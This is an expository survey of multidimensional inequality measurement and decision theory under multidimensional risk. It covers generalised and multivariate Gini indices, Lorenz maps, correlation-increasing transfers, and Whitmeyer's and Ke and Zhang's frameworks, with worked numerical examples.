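The *Lorenz curve* L(u) gives the share of all income that the poorest fraction u of the population receives. If all incomes are equal, L(u) = u, and the *Gini index* is twice the area between this diagonal and the curve. Suppose four people have incomes of 0, 20, 40 and 100, the outcomes of the payment X in the first example. The poorest two receive 12.5% of the total, and the Gini index is 0.5.

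We can also derive the index from the dual theory. With the weights φ(u) = 2(1 − u), the value of these four incomes is 20, so the society is as good as one in which everyone has 20. The mean income is 40, so the Gini index, which is the fraction of the mean lost to inequality, is 1 − 20/40 = 1/2.

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, allowed any weights that do not increase with rank. He derived these *generalised Gini functions* from the Pigou–Dalton principle and an axiom of comonotonic independence. Yaari later derived the same formula for risk. In Weymark's setting, the axiom expresses neutrality about the source of income differences. If two wage distributions and the income from capital all rank people in the same way, adding the capital income to both distributions cannot reverse the ordering of the two distributions. A lower-paid person never receives more of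 this capital income than a higher-paid one, so it cannot compensate for low wages, just as comonotonic payments cannot hedge each other.

### Evaluating one attribute at a time

Gajdos and Weymark (2005), in *Multidimensional generalized Gini indices*, extended the axioms to several attributes. They call two allocations comonotonic if both rank people identically in every attribute, so that the richest person is also the best educated and the healthiest. They add a separability axiom, which lets the evaluator treat the attributes one by one. A generalised Gini function first summarises the distribution of each attribute, and a second function then combines the results. The form of the second function depends on the number of attributes and on the version of the comonotonicity axiom.

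The first stage discards all information about who has what. The evaluation is therefore the same for Split, where half the population has a unit of income and the other half a unit of education, as for Joint, where half has both and half has nothing. Decancq and Lugo (2009) compare two multidimensional Gini indices and find the one that is sensitive to correlation more attractive. They apply both indices to Russian household data on expenditure, health and education.

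Galichon and Henry describe one of Gajdos and Weymark's theorems as a special case of their own, in which the attributes are independent of one another and so are the coordinates of the reference distribution μ. The μ-quantile function then splits into the ordinary quantile functions Q_i of the attributes. With the inequality-averse weights c − αu, the evaluation becomes

γ(X) = Σ_i ∫₀¹ (c_i − αm_i(t)) Q_i(t) dt,

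where m_i is the quantile function of the ith coordinate of μ. Since m_i rises with t, the weights fall with rank, and each term is a generalised Gini function.

But the two evaluations agree only on allocations with independent attributes, where knowing a person's income doesn't help predict their education, and few societies are like this. With μ uniform on the unit square and the weights (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂), the separate Gini functions add up to 0.25 for Split, for Joint and for two independent coin tosses. The multivariate formula gives 0.25 for the independent tosses but 0.33 for Split and Joint.

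### When the rich become the best educated

A *correlation-increasing transfer* rearranges two people's bundles so that one has the larger amount of every attribute and the other has the smaller. Such transfers turn Split into Joint without changing the distribution of either attribute. Kai-yuen Tsui proposed a criterion under which they always increase inequality. Weymark (2003) discusses this criterion in *The Normative Approach to the Measurement of Multidimensional Inequality*, alongside indices that he derives from social evaluations.

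Galichon and Henry cite François Bourguignon and Satya Chakravarty's objection that people may see some attributes as complements instead of substitutes. If the attributes are left and right shoes, nobody in Split has a pair, while half the people in Joint do.

This objection is stronger as a point about how good a society is than about how unequal it is. Suppose everyone has the same increasing utility function. After a correlation-increasing transfer, one person has at least as much of everything as either had before, and the other has at most as much, so the gap in utility between them cannot shrink. In the shoe example, everyone in Split has zero utility, so Split is perfectly equal. Joint is less equal but has higher total utility. An index derived from a social evaluation function reflects both total utility and its distribution, so it can fall when the gap widens. *Lorenz map, inequality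 ordering and curves based on multidimensional rearrangements* (Fan, Henry and colleagues, 2022) avoids the objection by measuring inequality in outcomes instead of welfare.

Galichon and Henry's evaluation can rank either Split or Joint higher, depending on μ. If people's weights for income and education are nearly equal, it ranks Split higher, as Tsui would. If one weight is high where the other is low, it ranks Joint higher.

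However, neither position holds in general. For given distributions of the separate attributes, an inequality-averse evaluation is lowest when the attributes have the same dependence as μ. Tsui's criterion requires it to be lowest when each person has the same rank in every attribute, but no μ with a density has this dependence. For every μ with a density, some correlation-increasing transfers therefore raise the evaluation. An evaluation can fully satisfy Tsui's criterion only in the limiting case where one weight is an increasing function of the other.

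### Who should choose the reference distribution

An individual can find their own μ by answering questions about simple gambles. The same questions make sense for societies, such as how good a society is if a fraction p of its people have a certain bundle and the rest have nothing. But people will give different answers, and Galichon and Henry offer no rule for choosing among the answers. Market prices can't provide one either, because under the translation a state price becomes the price of giving a dollar to one person rather than another, and no market sets such prices.

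With one attribute, averaging the citizens' weights at each rank gives another generalised Gini function. This fails with several attributes. Suppose two inequality-averse citizens have references μ₁ and μ₂, and the average of their evaluations satisfies comonotonic independence for some reference ν. The average is then additive for ν-comonotonic allocations. Since each citizen's evaluation of a sum is at least the sum of the separate evaluations, each citizen's evaluation must also be additive for these allocations. By the theorem of Ekeland and colleagues on changes of reference, μ₁ and μ₂ must then each be a shifted and rescaled copy of ν. If μ₁ and μ₂ differ in any other way, averaging the citizens' evaluations violates comonotonic independence.

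Someone therefore has to choose μ on ethical grounds, and the most defensible procedure is probably to publish results for several references.

### Lorenz maps

Fan and colleagues generalise the Lorenz curve to two attributes, using μ uniform on the unit square. They scale each attribute to have mean 1 and define the *Lorenz map*

L_X(r₁, r₂) = E[Q_X(U) × 1{U₁ ≤ r₁ and U₂ ≤ r₂}],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The map has two components, the shares of the two resources that go to people whose ranks are at most r₁ and r₂. These people make up a fraction r₁r₂ of the population. If everyone has the same bundle, both shares are therefore r₁r₂.

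An allocation is *more unequal in the Lorenz order* than another if both components of its map are at least as low as the other's at every r. Fan and colleagues apply this to Split and Joint with all amounts doubled, so that the means are 1. At r = (1/2, 1/2), the lowest-ranked quarter of the population has a quarter of each resource in Split and nothing in Joint. Joint's map is nowhere above Split's, so Joint is more unequal, as Tsui would want.

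The order is only partial. For a complete ranking, they define a Gini index from the average distance between the map and r₁r₂:

G(X) = 1 − 2 ∫∫ (L₁ + L₂) dr₁ dr₂.

If the attributes are independent, G is the average of their separate Gini indices. G also satisfies comonotonic independence. The table compares G on the doubled examples with ρ_μ(X) − 1, an index that Fan and colleagues attribute to Galichon and Henry.

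| Index | Split | Independent coin tosses | Joint | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the separate Gini indices | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| ρ_μ(X) − 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| G(X) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

Fan, Henry and colleagues reject the index in the second row because it is highest when the attributes are independent. This contradicts the intuition that inequality is worse when the same people have several advantages.

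Their own index has a different drawback because it counts Split as perfectly equal, even though half the people have no income and the other half have no education. They defend this by calling an allocation *egalitarian* if everyone's bundle has the same total value at some positive prices. This definition brings back the valuation at fixed prices that the multivariate theory was meant to avoid.

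The index G can also fall when an allocation becomes riskier in the concave order. Suppose half the people have (1.5, 1.5) and the other half have (0.5, 0.5), which gives G = 0.33. If the poorer half is then split so that a quarter of the population has (1, 0) and a quarter has (0, 1), this is a mean-preserving spread, but G falls to 0.29. G falls because the spread moves the richer half out of the corners of the square where one rank is high and the other low, and these corners have high weights in G.

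Fan and colleagues acknowledge that G is not consistent with the usual multivariate majorization. It is consistent with a narrower class of spreads, in which people with a higher rank in either coordinate gain more of both resources.

If μ is uniform, no index that satisfies comonotonic independence can both penalise every mean-preserving spread and rank Joint as more unequal than Split. Penalising every spread requires the weights c − αu, which rank Split and Joint equally. Fan and colleagues keep μ uniform and give up penalising every spread. Moving μ towards the diagonal would secure both properties, and seems the better choice for anyone who thinks that averaging two people's bundles never makes a society less equal.

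They apply their method to income and wealth in the United States from 1989 to 2019, using the Survey of Consumer Finances. The separate Lorenz curves give mixed evidence on whether inequality rose between 2007 and 2010. The bivariate Gini index fell, because lower income inequality and a weaker link between income and wealth outweighed higher wealth inequality. Of the four years they compare in detail, 2016 appears the most unequal, followed by 2007, 2010 and 1992, even though income and wealth were least closely linked in 2016. They measure wealth as total assets, without subtracting debts. This could matter when comparing 2007 with 2010, because house prices fell between those years while many mortgage debts did not.

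### The share of the middle class

Hallin and Mordant (2022), in *Center-Outward Multiple-Output Lorenz Curves and Gini Indices: a measure transportation approach*, start from the middle of the distribution instead of the bottom. They use the spherical uniform reference and measure the share of each attribute that goes to the most central fraction u of the population, those with a centre-outward rank of at most u. One aim is to define a middle class by several characteristics at once. They cite a study of Canadian incomes by Russell Davidson, who considered such a definition ideal but beyond the scope of his work.

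If the central fraction u of the population has a fraction u of every attribute, for every u, the Lorenz curve is the diagonal. Their main Gini index is the average distance from the diagonal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They illustrate it with United Nations indices of education and income for 144 countries.

| Year | Centre-outward Gini index |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.114 |
| 2000 | 0.127 |
| 2010 | 0.109 |
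| 2020 | 0.100 |

Hallin and Mordant interpret the change from 1990 to 2020 as a decline in concentration. But the index can be zero even when incomes are unequal. If incomes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the middle half of the population has half the income and the middle tenth has a tenth of it, so the centre-outward index is zero, while the ordinary Gini index is 1/3. The centre-outward index is also zero for any continuous allocation that is symmetric about its mean, with any number of attributes. It therefore measures how much the central groups' average bundle differs from the overall average, not how much people's bundles differ from one another.

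Two of their other measures do respond to distance. One is the convex function whose gradient is the quantile map, averaged over all directions. It rose more steeply from the centre in 1990 than in 2020, which supports their view that countries have become less spread out. The other is the average distance between two randomly chosen bundles, divided by twice the average length of a bundle. It equals the ordinary Gini index when there is only one attribute, and it can be computed without a quantile map.

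The figures in the table are also a poor measure of inequality between people. They give every country the same weight, Luxembourg as much as Brazil, and exclude differences within countries.

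## Rankings that aggregate attributes before measuring risk

In the multivariate dual theory, the attributes stay separate until the last step. The main alternatives first turn each bundle into a number and then measure the risk of that number, so ordinary quantiles are enough. The simplest way is to add the attributes at fixed prices, but then some gambles between different bundles count as riskless. A utility function for bundles or an average over several price vectors gives more flexible rankings.

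### Rank-dependent utility over bundles

Let u be a utility function for bundles and φ a weight function on [0,1]. Rank-dependent utility assigns the prospect X the value

V(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(t) Q_{u(X)}(t) dt,

where Q_{u(X)} is the ordinary quantile function of the random utility u(X). With constant weights this is expected utility, and with one attribute and u(x) = x it is Yaari's theory.

The table uses φ(t) = 2(1 − t), which puts 3/4 of the weight on the worse half of the outcomes.

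| Utility function | Split | Joint | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| √(x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| √x₁ + √x₂ | 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

Under expected utility, a person with the third utility function is indifferent between Split and Joint. Here that person prefers Split, because Split gives utility 1 in both states, while Joint gives 2 or 0. A person's attitude to correlation therefore depends on both u and φ.

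Rank-dependent utility can describe someone who wants left and right shoes in pairs, as in the first row, but the multivariate dual theory can't, because in that theory attributes trade off at fixed rates when there is no risk.

*Choquet expected utility* extends the approach to unknown probabilities by replacing them with a *capacity*, which gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. A larger event never has a lower weight, but the weights of two disjoint events need not add up to that of their union. Suppose Joint pays if a certain party wins an election, and the person gives each result a weight of 0.4. With utility x₁ + x₂, Joint is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If Split pays a dollar after one result and a euro after the other, it is worth 1. Law invariance no longer applies because there are no probabilities.

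### Gambles between equally good bundles

Under both theories, a gamble between equally good bundles is exactly as good as either bundle. Someone indifferent between (1,0) and (0,1) must therefore be indifferent between Split and a sure dollar.

The multivariate dual theory has no such rule. With μ uniform on the unit square and weights (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂), a sure dollar and a sure euro are each worth 1/2, but Split is worth only 1/3. A person with these preferences would pay to avoid a coin toss between two things they like equally. This makes sense if they have to plan ahead, for instance by booking a trip to one of the two countries before the toss. It is hard to defend if they can wait for the outcome, because either outcome is as good to them as a sure dollar.

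### Schmeidler's comonotonicity

Choquet expected utility comes from an independence axiom for prospects that are comonotonic in Schmeidler's sense. Two prospects X and Y are comonotonic if the person never strictly prefers X's outcome in one state to X's outcome in another while strictly preferring Y's outcomes in those states in the opposite order. Vectors have no natural complete order, so this definition orders them by the person's preferences. When there is only one attribute and more of it is better, the definition agrees with the usual one.

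With several attributes, neither Schmeidler's comonotonicity nor μ-comonotonicity implies the other:

- Someone who is indifferent between (1,0) and (0,1) has no favourite state under Split or under Split′, which pays the other attribute in each state. The two prospects are therefore comonotonic in Schmeidler's sense. But they are not μ-comonotonic for any μ with a density.
- Suppose one coin toss pays a dollar or nothing and an independent one pays a euro or nothing. With μ uniform on the unit square, the two prospects are μ-comonotonic. But in some states only the dollar toss pays, and in others only the euro toss pays. For anyone who wants more of both currencies, the tosses are not comonotonic in Schmeidler's sense.

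The first example is compatible with Schmeidler's axiom because Schmeidler mixes prospects differently from Galichon and Henry. Galichon and Henry average the payments, so Split and Split′ hedge each other perfectly and an equal mixture of them is Sure. In Schmeidler's theory, outcomes are lotteries with known probabilities, so the same mixture gives a coin toss between (1,0) and (0,1) in each state, which the person in the example finds no better than Split. If we combined Schmeidler's comonotonicity with averages of payments, that person would have to find Sure no better than Split, whatever the rest of their preferences.

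### Additivity over independent risks

Whitmeyer keeps law invariance and respect for first-order stochastic dominance but replaces comonotonic independence with *invariance to independent background risk*. Under this axiom, if Z is independent of X and Y, then X is at least as good as Y exactly when X + Z is at least as good as Y + Z. A person whose preferences satisfy the axiom can choose between two contracts without considering unrelated risks.

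Yaari's theory violates the axiom even for single payments. A risk-averse person who is indifferent between a coin toss and a sure payment can prefer the toss once we add a second, independent toss to both, because the two tosses diversify each other.

Let Φ(X) be the certainty equivalent of X in units of the bundle e = (1,1). The axiom then means that Φ(X + Y) = Φ(X) + Φ(Y) whenever X and Y are independent. Whitmeyer's theorem states that for bounded prospects, the certainty equivalents that satisfy all three conditions are exactly those of the form

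Φ(X) = ∫ K_a(q·X) dm(a, q), with K_a(Z) = (1/a) log E[e^{aZ}].

Here q is a vector of non-negative prices at which e costs 1, and m is a probability distribution over pairs (a, q). The number K_a(Z) is the *entropic certainty equivalent* of the single payment Z. For a risky payment, it is below the mean if a is negative and above the mean if a is positive. It is the mean for a = 0, the worst possible payment for a = −∞, and the best possible payment for a = ∞. To value X, we convert it to a single payment at prices q, take the entropic certainty equivalent of that payment, and average over m.

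Every such average is additive, because E[e^{a(Z + W)}] = E[e^{aZ}] E[e^{aW}] for independent payments Z and W. The converse takes three steps.

1. Suppose K_a(q·X) ≥ K_a(q·Y) for all a and q. By a theorem of Tobias Fritz, for every ε > 0 there is an independent prospect Z such that X + εe + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z.
2. The conditions on Φ then give Φ(X) + ε + Φ(Z) ≥ Φ(Y) + Φ(Z). Letting ε go to zero yields Φ(X) ≥ Φ(Y).
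3. So Φ(X) depends only on the numbers K_a(q·X), and it is additive and nondecreasing in them. We can extend it to a positive linear functional on all continuous functions of (a, q), and every such functional is an integral with respect to some measure m.

For example, let m put all its weight on a = −1 and q = (1/2,1/2). Split is then worth 1/2 in both states, so its certainty equivalent is 0.5. Joint is worth 1 or 0, and its certainty equivalent is −log[(1 + e⁻¹)/2] ≈ 0.38. The table adds two other choices of m.

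| Weight on a and q | Split | Independent coin tosses | Joint | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = −1, q = (1/2,1/2) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| a = −1, half on q = (1,0) and half on q = (0,1) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| a = 1, q = (1/2,1/2) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

For bundles that are certain, all three people exchange the attributes one for one, because only the average price vector matters. The first person adds up the attributes before measuring risk. The second measures the risk of each attribute separately and then averages the results, so correlation between the attributes has no effect.

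### Risk aversion implies aversion to correlation

Every risk-averse person in Whitmeyer's family weakly prefers Split to Joint. To prove this, we first show that risk aversion rules out any weight on positive a. Consider a prize that gives n units of every attribute with probability e^{−bn}, for some b > 0. As n grows, the mean of the prize goes to zero, but K_a grows in proportion to n for every a above b. A person who puts any weight on such a would therefore value the prize above its mean once n is large enough.

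At any prices q = (p, 1 − p), Split is worth p or 1 − p, and Joint is worth 1 or 0, each with probability 1/2. Both have mean 1/2, and Joint's values are at least as spread out, so K_a is at least as high for Split for every a ≤ 0. Averaging over m preserves the inequality, so the person likes Split at least as much as Joint. The person is indifferent only if m puts all its weight on a = 0 or on price vectors that give one of the attributes no value.

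By contrast, risk-averse preferences based on optimal transport can rank Joint above Split, depending on μ. In the multivariate dual theory, the relative weights of dollars and euros vary between states. In Whitmeyer's formula, each price vector q is the same in every state, so the attributes are perfect substitutes within each evaluation. Whitmeyer's family is therefore poorly suited to describing a risk-averse person who sees the attributes as complements.

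The family also gives odd values to large stakes. In the first row of the table, Joint is worth 0.38. If it pays ten units of each attribute instead of one, it is worth only 0.69, and no increase in the stakes can raise its value above log 2 ≈ 0.693. Putting weight on several values of a, including some at or near zero, reduces this problem. In the multivariate dual theory, by contrast, multiplying all payments by ten always multiplies the value by ten.

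### Comparing two income streams

When the attributes are payments at different dates, q is a vector of discount factors. Economists who disagree about the right discount factor can still agree that one sure stream is better than another if it has the higher present value at every factor. Whitmeyer extends this test to risky streams by requiring K_a(q·X) ≥ K_a(q·Y) for every discount factor and every a.

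Suppose contract A pays 3 this year and either 1 or 5 next year, with equal probability. Contract B pays 2 this year and 3.5 next year for certain. With a discount factor δ, the prices are 1/(1 + δ) for this year and δ/(1 + δ) for next year, so a contract that pays c in both years has value c.

| Discount factor | A, a = 0 | A, a = −1 | A, a = −∞ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.79 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
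| 0.9 | 3.00 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 2.71 |

A has the higher expected value at every discount factor up to 1. But with a = −1, a patient person with δ = 0.9 prefers B and an impatient one with δ = 0.5 prefers A, so the test ranks neither contract above the other.

The test is very strict. Because B is riskless and a can be −∞, A passes only if its worst outcome has at least B's present value at every discount factor. For A to pass, its first payment would have to rise from 3 to 4.5. Someone who considers extreme risk aversion irrelevant could limit the range of a, but would have to justify the limit.

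### The order in which people combine attributes and risk

These theories differ in whether a person combines the attributes or measures the risk first. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, distinguish three procedures:

- *Attributes first*: calculate the utility of each possible bundle, then take the expected value.
- *Risk first*: calculate an expected utility for each attribute, then combine the results.
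- *One attribute at a time*: evaluate the risk in one attribute given the outcome of another, combine the two, and then take the expected value over the first.

The table gives an example of each. In the last row, the person adds the first attribute to the certainty equivalent of the second, given the first.

| Procedure | Formula | Split | Independent coin tosses | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes first | E[√(X₁ + X₂)] | 1 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
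| Risk first | √(E[X₁] + E[X₂]) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One at a time | E[X₁ + (E[√X₂ given X₁])²] | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

With the first procedure, the independent tosses are always worth the average of Split and Joint, because they are a probability mixture of the two. With the second, all three prospects are equally good. Only the third can rank the independent tosses above or below both others. Ke and Zhang interpret the attributes as the wealth of two generations. A planner who ranks the independent tosses highest then values social mobility, because with independent tosses a family's past wealth does not determine its future wealth.

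The risk-first procedure also ranks gambles between equally good bundles differently. If the attributes are two people's incomes, a planner can prefer Split to (1,0) for certain because Split gives both people a chance of receiving income.

Ke and Zhang's main theorem gives seven axioms under which a person's preferences have a tree structure that combines these procedures. The person evaluates attributes at the same node jointly, those on different branches separately, and those further down a branch conditionally on the ones above. Much of the tree, but not always all of it, can be inferred from the person's choices. For example, if changing only the correlation between two attributes affects the person's ranking, the two cannot be on different branches. But for someone who maximises the expected value of √x₁ + √x₂, every tree gives the same ranking. In such cases, Ke and Zhang choose the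 simplest tree and prove that it is unique.

Their axioms require expected utility for risks in any single attribute, so they exclude the multivariate dual theory except in the risk-neutral case. Yet under that theory, a risk-averse person with a uniform reference distribution ranks the payments as the person in the last row does, with Split and Joint equally good and the independent tosses worse. A small change in the payments distinguishes the two people. If the dollar payment rises by one cent whenever the euro toss pays, the euro payment can be inferred from the dollar amount, and the value in the last row jumps from 0.75 to about 1. The value under the multivariate dual theory barely changes.

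The paper is purely theoretical and contains no new experiment, so it does not establish which procedure people use. For evidence, Ke and Zhang cite experiments by Tversky and Kahneman and by Rabin and Weizsäcker, in which people make two choices at once:

1. a sure gain of $2.40, or a 25% chance of gaining $10;
2. a sure loss of $7.50, or a 75% chance of losing $10.

At least 28% of participants take the sure gain and the risky loss. The opposite choices have the same probabilities and pay ten cents more in each case. Anyone who first added up the two payments would notice this, so these participants seem to have evaluated the choices separately. The experiments suggest that theories in which people aggregate first may describe behaviour poorly, even where aggregation is easy. Since both payments are in dollars, the experiments do not test how people treat imperfect substitutes.

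People can evaluate risks separately without making such mistakes. Ke and Zhang consider people who divide their sources of income into groups and add up the groups' certainty equivalents. If the sources are independent and these people use the same entropic certainty equivalent K_a for every group, they avoid dominated choices, because K_a is additive over independent payments. Whitmeyer's theorem depends on the same property.

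With other utility functions, separate evaluation can make people prefer income from a single source. Suppose someone has utility √x for income from each source and owns two independent coin tosses, one from each source, that each pay 0 or 1. Evaluated separately, each toss is worth 0.25, so together they are worth 0.5. The same total paid by one source is worth 0.73.

### Comparing the approaches

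| Approach | Property given up | Inputs | Attitude to correlation if risk averse | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted μ-quantiles | Gambles between equally good bundles are as good as the bundles | μ and a weight function for each attribute | Either, depending on μ | Solve a transport problem |
| Rank-dependent utility | Independence for mixtures of μ-comonotonic payments | Utility of bundles and one weight function | Either, depending on u and φ | Sort the utilities |
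| Choquet expected utility | The same, and law invariance | Utility of bundles and a weight for every event | Either, depending on u and the capacity | Sort the utilities |
| Whitmeyer's averages | Independence for mixtures of μ-comonotonic payments | Distribution over pairs (a, q) | Dislike or indifference | Average a few logarithms |
| Risk first | Independence for lotteries over whole bundles | Utility for each attribute and a rule for combining them | Indifference | Use each attribute's distribution separately |

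The alternatives are easier to compute than weighted μ-quantiles, but some need inputs that are hard to obtain. For example, a capacity on ten states has 1,022 free weights. Rank-dependent utility uses only the ordinary quantiles of u(X), so extra attributes do not slow down estimation, but the user must specify the utility of every bundle, which becomes harder with each attribute. A set-valued risk measure does not require this utility function, but it leaves many prospects unranked.
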